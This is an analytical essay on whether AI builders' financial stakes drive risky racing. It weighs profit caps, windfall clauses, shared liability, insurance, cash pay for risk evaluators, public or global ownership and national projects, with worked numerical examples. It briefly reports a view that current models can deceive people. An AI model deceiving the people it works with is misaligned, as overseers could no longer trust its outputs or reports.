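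A cap on investors' returns could miss large profits that an investor makes as a supplier. Anthropic has agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services. If a fifth of that were profit, Amazon would earn $20 billion, and a cap on returns from its Anthropic shares would not reduce that amount. Amazon would still want Anthropic to grow quickly and buy more computing power.

Executives can have similar interests. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the fusion company Helion and the online forum Reddit. Even on fair terms, such deals could make the executive less dependent on capped shares.

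A large investor can also get a start-up's people and technology without buying the company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google did this with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI by hiring staff and licensing the technology. If a capped company's researchers moved to an uncapped one in such a deal, later profits from their work would not be capped.

Ordinary employees have fewer ways around a cap, so it should influence them more than it influences Microsoft. But they can leave for a rival that offers uncapped shares, or ask for a higher salary, which Weiss counts among the costs of capping. He concludes that caps work best when investors mainly want money, have no other business with the company, and expect profits near the limit. Most of the largest investors in frontier AI do have other business with the companies they fund.

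### Windfall clauses and legal caps

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed the windfall clause in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and would do so while such profits were still unlikely. The clause would cover only profits large enough to require a transformative advance in AI, so most companies would never pay and the promise would cost little at first. OpenAI's cap limited each investor's return, while a windfall clause applies to the whole company's profits and usually leaves the owners part of every extra dollar. The owners' potential gains therefore remain unlimited, but rise less steeply with profits.

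Such a clause has the strongest effect around its threshold. Suppose it takes half of all value above $1 trillion from the owners. In the launch example, their gain falls from $500 billion to $250 billion but they still have $1 trillion to lose, so the risk they would accept falls from 50% to 25%. If the company were worth $10 trillion and launching still added half its value, they would accept about 45%, because the clause would take nearly half of what they could lose as well as half of what they could gain, leaving the ratio between the two almost unchanged. In a race like the one Tan models, giving half the prize to the public also has only a modest effect.

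Owners have little reason to resist a windfall clause while vast profits seem remote, because the promise seems unlikely to cost them much. But the promise is fragile, because owners will have a strong reason to remove the clause once such profits become plausible. OpenAI adopted its cap on returns early and removed it as vast profits became more plausible. Two attorneys general could have blocked that change, and an ordinary company's clause would lack even that protection.

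Governments could instead cap returns at all AI companies by law and collect the excess as tax. Companies couldn't vote to remove the cap, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money, perhaps on a basic income for everyone. A company would not lose investors or staff to uncapped rivals in the same country, but it could still lose them to rivals abroad, so if one country acted alone, the work might move elsewhere. The law would also need to stop companies from splitting into smaller ones, each with its own cap, or from spending their excess profits before the tax was due.

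The usual objection to capping returns is that it deters investment. Weiss explains that venture capital funds rely on a few huge successes to pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups, of which 99 fail and one returns 500 times the amount invested in it. The fund turns $100 million into $500 million. With a 100-fold cap, it would only get its $100 million back, and nobody would invest in the fund.

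This is a good objection to capping young companies. It is much weaker for the largest, since a 100-fold return on a company worth $1 trillion would make it worth $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. A lower cap could put investors off, but some supporters of legal caps would welcome that because they want less profit-driven work on AGI. Weiss counts any delay to AI as a loss to society, however risky the AI. Whether less investment would be good or bad therefore depends on how dangerous the delayed systems are, which is the subject of premise 1 of the argument.

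### Making owners pay for more of the harm

A law could override limited liability and let courts hold shareholders liable as well as the company. Until the 1930s, shareholders in an American national bank that failed could owe up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment.

If the owners in the launch example could lose another $1 trillion of their own money, they would accept an added risk of 25% instead of 50%. If the owners' gain were the only benefit, the right level for society would be 0.5%. To bring the owners down to that level, the law would have to put $100 trillion of their money at risk.

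Such a rule would affect some owners much more than others. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, has a huge business whose assets a court could take. A founder whose entire fortune is in Anthropic shares would already have lost everything in a catastrophe that destroyed the company. The rule might therefore make corporate investors cautious, and they could refuse to supply more money or chips. But it would barely change the incentives of the founders who run the company. Rich investors might also sell to people with little to lose, or hold their shares through a company with few assets.

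Compulsory insurance would make companies pay something before a disaster happened. Suppose the law required each company to hold $20 billion of cover, which Trout estimates is roughly the most insurers could provide for one company. An insurer that estimated a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full amount would charge at least $200 million a year. A company that reduced the chance to 0.1% could save $180 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of safety work.

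The premium would have almost no effect on the decision to launch, because an extra percentage point of risk would cost the company $200 million, while launching would gain its owners $500 billion. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more. If a company couldn't operate without insurance, the insurer could demand inspections or tests first, which would give frontier AI a kind of gatekeeper it lacks.

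An insurer, however, can lose no more than the cover it has sold. It therefore has the same financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident as a $100 trillion catastrophe, and would concentrate on whichever was more likely. If premiums don't depend on how safely companies behave, insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the cost.

### Making rivals pay

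*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies should have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system of guaranty associations, in which insurance companies help to pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

Friedman proposes sharing liability among AI companies because no company could pay for the worst disasters alone. He cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Suppose four AI companies are worth $1 trillion each and one causes $3 trillion of damage. Under ordinary liability, the victims receive at most $1 trillion. Under Friedman's scheme, the other three companies contribute the missing $2 trillion, or about $670 billion each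 if they are equally risky.

Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. If one company had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the expected cost to each of the others would be almost $7 billion. Friedman expects them to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that keep AI systems under control. At present, a company has too little reason to develop such tools for others, because rivals can copy them and the public gets most of the benefit. The companies might also set up a joint insurance fund, as large American law firms have done, with better cover for members that meet higher standards. Because these agreements would be between competitors, Friedman suggests explicitly exempting them from competition law.

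Friedman considers the objection that a company might be less careful if its rivals would pay for its mistakes. His simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the guilty company has run out of money. He has doubts about this rule, because the failing company might have the best safety research, and a less scrupulous buyer could acquire its staff and technology. Alternatively, the law could make rivals pay earlier but treat their payments as loans that the guilty company must repay. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, since companies that can't pay for a disaster leave the cost to its victims. Rivals at least have some chance of preventing the disaster.

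The scheme would do less to change the guilty company's own decision. In the example, that company loses its $1 trillion with or without the scheme, so its owners would still accept a 50% risk to gain $500 billion. Any improvement would have to come from pressure by the other companies, which would need the right to inspect a rival's work and some way to stop it. Each company might also leave the monitoring to the others.

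In the racing models, Gan's companies and Tan's players race even though a disaster would hurt them all, which is a further reason for doubt. Shared liability would therefore be most useful if it led to enforceable agreements. Without them, it might mainly ensure that more victims received compensation.

How the law divided the cost among companies would also matter. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI, so that riskier companies would pay more. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a company's size better than its safety efforts. A large company that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also included some measure of safety.

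Friedman acknowledges that shared liability depends on a court first finding someone liable. If a hospital never learns which model a criminal used to attack it, there are no damages to share.

### After an existential disaster

If an AI system killed everyone, no court could award damages and no victim could receive them. Insurers and rival companies would be gone too, and a capped company would have no excess returns to give away. The founder would also be dead, so the threat of further liability adds nothing to a founder's fear of dying.

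Payments that fall due earlier avoid this problem in principle. Examples include insurance premiums and Tan's deposit, which a company would forfeit for launching without a safety certificate. However, insurers wouldn't charge for the risk of extinction unless the law required it, because they would never have to pay a claim afterward.

Courts could also charge a company heavily for a near miss. Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody would survive. If the court valued that catastrophe at $100 trillion, the practice would impose an expected loss of $100 billion that no one could collect. Because the minor accident happens only one time in ten, the court would have to charge $1 trillion for each one to recover that loss. That is most of Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. The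 court would also have to decide that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, and the company would have a strong financial incentive to argue that it was lower.

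## What would change if builders held no stake, or the public held it?

Profit caps and liability rules change what builders gain or lose but leave them as owners. Other proposals change who owns the profits. These often mix two separate measures: taking the stake away from the people who make the decisions, and giving it to someone else, usually the public.

If the government took half of all the shares in the launch example, the founder's shares would be worth $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and launching would bring the founder $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion. The founder would still accept a 50% added risk of a catastrophe they would survive, because the possible gain and loss would both halve. (If the catastrophe would kill the founder too, the accepted risk would fall from 1% to about 0.5%.) The public would be much richer, but the founder would have the same incentive to risk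 other people's property. A company could instead pay its decision-makers only in cash. That would change their incentives but give the public nothing, since the other shareholders would own slightly more.

### Paying evaluators in cash

An AI company's risk evaluators test new models and tell managers whether they seem safe to build and release. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, points out that companies pay nearly all their staff, including evaluators, substantially in shares. Those shares will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so evaluators could lose a lot of money by warning that a model is unsafe. Scholl proposes paying them in cash instead.

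Suppose an evaluator owns $10 million of shares and finds a flaw in a model. Reporting it would delay the model and lower the share price by 5%, costing the evaluator $500,000. Few people would knowingly hide a serious danger for that amount, but Kunda's research suggests that the money could bias how they read an ambiguous test result.

Cash pay suits evaluators better than it does the people who decide whether to launch. An evaluator only has to estimate the risk, but a decision-maker has to weigh it against the benefits, and one who gains nothing from launching may refuse risks worth taking. If only evaluators were paid in cash, though, the decision-makers would still own shares and could ignore an honest warning.

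Anthropic could afford to pay evaluators extra cash instead of shares. An extra $2 million a year for each of 200 evaluators would total $400 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue at the 2026 rate.

Recruitment is harder. Someone who received $1 million of Anthropic shares at $2.91, the average price at which staff can exercise their options, would have had $33 million at the end of the first day of trading, while someone who took cash would have had $1 million plus interest. Good researchers who expect that kind of growth may choose jobs that come with shares. But a cash-only job might attract people who doubt the company's prospects, and they could be good at finding faults. The company could also pay evaluators in shares of unrelated businesses, much as OpenAI once paid its founding team partly in Y Combinator stock.

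New pay rules would not remove the shares that evaluators already own, so a company would have to buy those back or let evaluators sell them quickly. Evaluators would still need their jobs and work beside colleagues whose shares could lose value because of a warning. Even an outside auditor with no shares usually wants the company to hire it again.

A commenter on Scholl's post adds that paying evaluators in cash looks easy to introduce, so whether a company does it would be some evidence of its motives. Outsiders could judge this only if companies published how they pay their evaluators.

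### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of every class of share.

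A seven-person commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. Commissioners could not own AI shares. They could not have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment, and they could not take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission. The bill would also protect the fund's board members from lawsuits if they put public safety ahead of profit.

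The bill would therefore move some control to people with no personal stake. Applied literally to Anthropic, it would give the fund half of the general vote, so the founders could no longer outvote everyone else. The fund would also hold one of two Class T shares, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could no longer choose a majority of the directors on its own. However, the company's managers would still decide whether to release a model, unless the board took over that decision.

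Two of the bill's less prominent rules would change the builders' incentives in opposite directions. Whenever a company gave new shares to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Paying staff in shares would therefore dilute the other owners twice as much, which would encourage companies to pay in cash. But the bill would make companies such as Google separate their AI work from their other businesses within 90 days. A Google researcher paid in the new company's shares would then have a stake that depended entirely on AI.

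The fund would own half of every large AI company, so it would have no financial reason to care which one won the race. In Gan's model, an owner like that could reduce the danger by making all the companies slow down together, which helps far more than one company slowing down alone. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, criticises the bill because it doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when the fund's representatives on every board would have the same goals. For safety, an effective ban is the greater worry, because it would stop the fund from setting a common speed.

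*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives his office's estimate that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, assuming it paid out 5% of its value, or $350 billion. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year, about 21 times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Any politician who had promised voters these payments would want AI profits to grow very quickly.

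The commission would have to promote public safety, financial solvency, workers' welfare, fair competition and environmental protection. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so commissioners would have to decide how much profit to give up for safety.

The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee on 18 June, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 recorded no further action in the months that followed. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Sanders said in an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the idea when they met.

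### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The company calls the policy ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory".

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company and wanted other AI companies to do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

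The newsletter writer Paul Morin (2026) calculated that the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. That is about $125 per American, and paying out 5% a year would give each person about $6 annually. OpenAI's staff, investors and directors would keep their roles and nearly all of their shares, so the builders' incentives would hardly change.

The government's incentives might change more. Shortly before news of the offer, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under a voluntary arrangement, companies had been giving officials up to 30 days' access to new models before release. The government was the closest thing American AI had to a gatekeeper, and OpenAI was now offering it a share of the profits. Morin asks whether the payment would be a dividend, which an owner receives by right, or a retainer, which keeps a professional friendly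 to a client. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation.

### Would a state that owned AI still regulate it?

The US government already has a financial interest in AI profits, because it takes 21% of them in corporation tax. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would add little to that interest, raising the government's share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would nearly triple the government's share, to about 60 cents.

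Direct payments could influence politics more than tax revenue does, because voters would notice them. If a pause in AI development cut the value of Sanders's fund by a fifth, each American would lose about $200 a year. They would know how much they had lost, but probably not whether the pause had prevented a disaster. President Trump expects public ownership to make AI more popular. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026), he said that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better".

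But people who own a company through their government would also suffer if the company caused a catastrophe. Suppose the US government owned the whole company in the launch example and counted all American losses but no foreign ones. If Americans bore 26% of the $100 trillion loss, in line with their share of the world economy, the government would accept an added risk of up to about 2%. That is much closer to the 0.5% acceptable to the world as a whole than to the 50% acceptable to private owners. Public ownership could correct most of the incentive problem if officials faithfully represented the public and looked far enough ahead.

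Morin cites Norway as evidence that a state can own shares and still regulate. Norway's oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion of shares, but only in foreign companies, so it is a poor test of how a state treats an industry it both owns and oversees.

The oil industry that supplies the fund is a better test. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns two-thirds of the largest producer, Equinor. Yet it has been strict about accidents. After the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, Norway tightened its offshore safety rules, and in 2004 it moved safety regulation to an agency separate from the one that manages the oil. It has been much less willing to give up revenue for the climate. Norway has ambitious targets for its own emissions, but it keeps licensing new exploration, and foreign customers burn most of the oil and gas. A state that depended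 on AI revenue might likewise prevent accidents that would soon hurt its own voters but tolerate a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other countries.

A government with shares might also refuse to let an AI company fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, raises this objection to Sanders's plan, and The Decoder raises it about OpenAI's offer. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing companies, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and private shareholders who expected one would accept more risk.

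Morin suggests ways to protect regulators, including non-voting shares, an independent manager and barriers between the fund and the agencies that review models. Non-voting shares would keep the government out of company decisions, but the government would then lack the control that Sanders wants it to have.

A state could instead hold a veto without a share of the profits. The US government holds a "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let the government stop a release but pay it no dividends. The government would then gain no more from a launch than it already does through taxes. The public would receive no money from the share, and a president could misuse the veto to punish a company or help its rival.

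### Letting the whole world buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, be able to buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom notes that the present system is already roughly like this.

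He wants investors to have a reason to defend the companies' property rights, because he fears that nationalisation would concentrate power. He also hopes that rival countries will feel less need to race if they can profit from an American success.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. But the lower figure assumes that ownership of AI companies is spread like ownership of other companies. Founders, staff and a few large investors own much of Anthropic and OpenAI, so ownership of those two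 is probably more unequal.

Wider ownership could also reduce risk, because an investor who owns part of every listed company has more to lose from a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe in the launch example also destroyed $20 trillion of value in other companies. A pension fund that owned the same fraction of every company would accept an added risk of about 2.4% ($500 billion divided by $21 trillion). Such investors would restrain the AI company only if they had enough votes. The founders of Anthropic, Alphabet and SpaceX can outvote them, and in Bostrom's example founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each.

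The effect on rival countries would probably be limited. Bostrom suggests letting a single country own up to perhaps 20% of an AI company. In Tan's racing example, guaranteeing the loser 20% of the prize would mean that players still launched once the AI was worth about $208 billion, up from $125 billion, while a player with no rival would wait until it was worth about $3.3 trillion. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects and hopes only that those projects might be smaller or less urgent.

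Critics can fairly object that the plan rewards people who helped create the danger. Founders and early investors could sell shares to the whole world at a high price, and the government would promise to respect their gains. Future builders might conclude that racing recklessly is profitable if they win. Bostrom counts the support of today's companies as an advantage, since a plan that powerful people oppose may never happen. He also asks critics to compare his model with realistic alternatives. These arguments may justify tolerating the reward, but they don't remove the incentive to race recklessly.

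The plan could also weaken regulation. Bostrom wants influential investors around the world to resist a government that tries to seize an AI company. Those investors might also resist a long safety pause, because it could lower their share prices. The host government would keep its legal power to order a pause, but many more people would have a financial reason to oppose one.

### Building AI without shareholders

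In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. His example is a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He presents this as permission to harm up to 50. A threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms acceptable, but it is reasonable to worry when a company helps to choose it.

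Ackerman also condemns the "capitalist nihilism" of researchers who keep building a technology they think might kill everyone. Yet some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb feared it would lead to catastrophe, and they worked for salaries.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could run a single AGI project safely, without recommending that it do so. The report proposes a board of technical experts whom Congress would authorise to approve or forbid the training of new models. Staff would have to report on a model at regular intervals, after each set increase in its computing power, and whenever it showed certain dangerous abilities. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge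 it anonymously through a representative.

Under this plan, nobody would need to satisfy shareholders. But the project's purpose would probably still be to beat America's adversaries to AGI, which could give its leaders a strong reason to ignore bad news. Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that warnings reach those leaders and that somebody can act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could be worse for national security than leaving the work to companies.

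Concentrated power would be a serious drawback of government control. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. A government that controlled AGI alone could use it to automate policing, propaganda and parts of the armed forces, and might no longer need many people's cooperation to stay in power. When a company builds AI and a government regulates it, each can obstruct the other.

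Taking over several large companies would also delay the work, and a government department might then develop AI more slowly than the companies had. People who think the race is too fast might welcome the delay, but it would be dangerous if a less careful country took the lead. A single project would at least end the race between American companies. Bostrom points out that the government could also do this without public ownership, by giving one private company the only licence to build AGI.

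Some of the best researchers might leave. Sanders's bill would cap pay for its commission's staff at a federal limit of less than $200,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what the average Anthropic employee holds in shares and options. A public project could pay above federal scales, but giving researchers stakes in its profits would recreate the original problem. Researchers who are already rich could afford either to join for a normal salary or to retire.

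The government could keep more of these people by hiring their companies as contractors, as it did for the atomic bomb. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the contractor's approved expenses and adds a fee that both sides agree on beforehand. US law limits the fee on research contracts of this type to 15% of the estimated cost. A company that spent $100 billion building a model for a $5 billion fee would earn the same fee whether the model was worth nothing or $10 trillion.

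A contractor paid this way gains nothing directly from an early launch, but has little reason to save money and may want the work to last as long as possible. A bonus for finishing early would address the delay but bring back the incentive to hurry. The contractor could also use what it learned to improve products it sells elsewhere, and so regain an open-ended stake. To prevent this, the government would have to own the model and the patents and keep the contractor out of the commercial AI business.

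Several governments could instead build AI together, perhaps on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Bostrom doubts that a similar body for AI could keep secrets while employing staff from many countries, or work as fast as a company. Such a body would end the race only if its members also banned other projects.

Another model is Intelsat, a satellite network that many governments owned together. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and received a financial return. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival network. Intelsat was later privatised, and its shares traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020. Public ownership of AI could also be temporary, as OpenAI's profit cap was.

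### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides? | Who profits? | Which incentive disappears or weakens? | Which new incentive appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for evaluators | The company's managers and directors, as before | The other shareholders | Evaluators no longer lose share wealth when they report a danger | Good researchers may prefer jobs that come with shares |
| Sanders's 50% levy | Managers and directors, with a public commission holding half the votes | The public and private shareholders, half each | Companies have less reason to pay staff in shares | Voters and politicians want large AI dividends |
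| OpenAI's offer of 5% | The company, as before | The public gets 5% | None among the builders | The government gains more from the releases it reviews |
| A golden share without profits | The company, subject to a government veto | Private shareholders | None among the builders, but officials can stop a launch without losing dividends | A president may use the veto for political ends |
| Open global investment | Companies, under the host government's rules | Anyone who can buy shares | Rival countries have slightly less to fear from losing | Investors worldwide have a reason to resist costly safety rules |
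| A national project | The government, perhaps through an expert board | The state | Builders no longer need to satisfy investors | Leaders want to beat other countries and keep power |
| Contractors on a fixed fee | The government | The state, with a limited fee for the contractor | The contractor gains nothing directly from an early launch | The contractor has little reason to save money or finish |
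| An international body | Member governments | Member governments | Members have less reason to race one another | Members compete for influence, and outsiders may build rivals |

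## Is the stake the core risk, or would companies race without it?

Suppose that every share in every frontier AI company passed to an owner who wanted no money from it, while the staff kept good fixed salaries. The stake would be the largest cause of the danger if most of the danger then went away, but one cause among several if most of it stayed.

"Core" can also mean the cause that is easiest to change. A doctor may treat a patient's high blood pressure rather than their genes, even if the genes do more harm, because pills exist for blood pressure. The stake could be the core risk in this sense without being the largest cause.

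Without the stake, much of the race would stop for lack of money, whatever happened to anyone's motives. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling up AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years. That is about $1.4 trillion a year, more than the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025. Most of the money comes from companies and investors who expect a return, and no charity or government has offered anything close to it. The stake therefore helps cause the race, at least by attracting the money that funds it. Premise 5 is a different claim, that the stake pulls builders towards too much risk. A race with less money could still be careless.

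### Rivalry between states

Government officials could want to win a race to build AI without owning shares in AI companies. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that he would not slow the technology down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects earlier examples. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the government's AI Action Plan later called it imperative for America and its allies to win.

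The usual argument for racing is that AGI would let one country dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with a game between two countries. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, even though each would score 3 if both held back.

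Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out most of the danger. Racing makes misaligned AI more likely, and a country that expects to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Suppose these dangers take 2 points from both countries whenever either one races. A country that races alone then scores 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival is certain to race, it scores 0 by racing and minus 2 by holding back, so it still races. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think neither should assume that the other will race.

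Rivalry with China doesn't fully explain the pace of American companies. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If China were their only worry, they could often all take an extra month or two and stay ahead. Each company's closest competitors are American, and they compete largely for commercial rewards. A government that wanted the longest possible lead would still object to the delay.

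Company leaders also cite the rivalry with China to support policies that suit their businesses. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China, and looser rules would also save OpenAI money. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China, which could protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Both may be sincere, but because each position also benefits the company, we can't tell from it whether the rivalry or profit matters more to them.

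### The fear that someone worse would win

OpenAI's early history is the best evidence that people will join the race without a stake. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy than Google's for-profit laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," Altman said in 2017, as quoted in Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had no shareholders then, and it entered the race partly because Google, the leader, was already in it. But OpenAI turned to investors within four years, so its history doesn't show that a builder without a stake can keep up.

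Amodei gives a similar reason for founding Anthropic. He believed a careful company at the frontier could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He acknowledges a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

In late 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued publicly over this reasoning. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised the demand that AI companies and their worried employees "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Alexander's fallback plan, in which the careful companies get as far ahead as they can, spend the lead on safety, and release their AI just before a reckless rival overtakes them. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist's plan to win the race, because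 in both, people who think of themselves as the good guys conclude that they should speed up.

Alexander replied, in a passage reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he would prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, or failing that, by the most safety-minded companies. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) adds an economic argument for staying ahead. He says monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. In his view, if the leaders paused, weaker companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.) Profits can pay for safety, but a company with a profit cap could use its profits in the same way.

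In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests a pause that largely answers the fear that a worse actor would take the lead. One company would stop training more capable models, move its researchers to safety work and existing products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but would not let someone worse win the race. If a company refused even this, fear of a worse actor would probably not be its only reason for racing. But Irving warns that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, which companies are not used to doing.

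### Power, fame and the wish to cure disease

In an interview published in October 2026, Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he does his job for power. He said this "would be closer to true", according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He also said that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. A cap on profits would not reduce any of these rewards, and none of them has an obvious limit.

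People can also hurry to build AI for unselfish reasons. In his September essay, Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believed that would want AI sooner even if they owned no shares.

But the hope of saving lives justifies only a small risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save 15 million people. That is about 0.2% of the eight billion people alive, so by this count getting AI a year earlier would justify at most an extra 0.2% chance of killing everyone.

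The evidence for these motives is mostly what leaders say about themselves, and they may prefer talking about curing diseases to talking about money. Money and power are also hard to separate, because a leader whose company attracts more investment has more of both. Without the financial stakes, leaders would still be ambitious, but they would have fewer data centres to work with.

### How hard the problem is

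A builder with no interest in money could still cause a catastrophe by mistake. So technical difficulty affects how much removing the stake would help, though it is not strictly a rival explanation, because the argument is about institutional risk.

Suppose building AI at full speed carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and another year of safety work would halve it. Taking the year would then reduce the risk by ten percentage points. If the chance were only 1%, the year would reduce it by half a point. And if the problem were so hard that a year's work achieved nothing, the builders would have to stop altogether. A financial reason to hurry therefore does the most harm when the problem is hard but time helps.

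Amodei thinks this describes the present. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, told Mills that he didn't believe AI could be scaled safely at all.

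Even a cautious nonprofit has a reason to build capable models, so that it can study them. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. But the people who would have to draw that conclusion own billions of dollars of shares, and motivated reasoning could make them slow to do so.

### Leaders who own little or plan to give it away

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. He told Vanity Fair that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He now regrets not taking shares, because going without them has made people trust him less.

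In the launch example, a leader with only a fixed salary to lose would accept no added risk. Yet OpenAI under Altman has kept nearly the same pace as rivals whose leaders own billions of dollars in shares. This suggests that a chief executive's own shares don't determine a company's pace. OpenAI's record is weaker evidence against the wider argument, because its employees and investors do own shares, and their pressure helped bring Altman back in 2023. Altman has also held stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

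A chief executive who owns no shares still has to raise money. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. The investors' stake can therefore push a company to hurry even if its chief executive has none. If a government or a charity paid for the computers instead, the company would still have to show progress, but its backers would not need ever-growing profits.

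Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own. Their shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*) and about $131 billion at the first day's closing price. Giving away that amount would leave each founder with roughly $4.7 billion.

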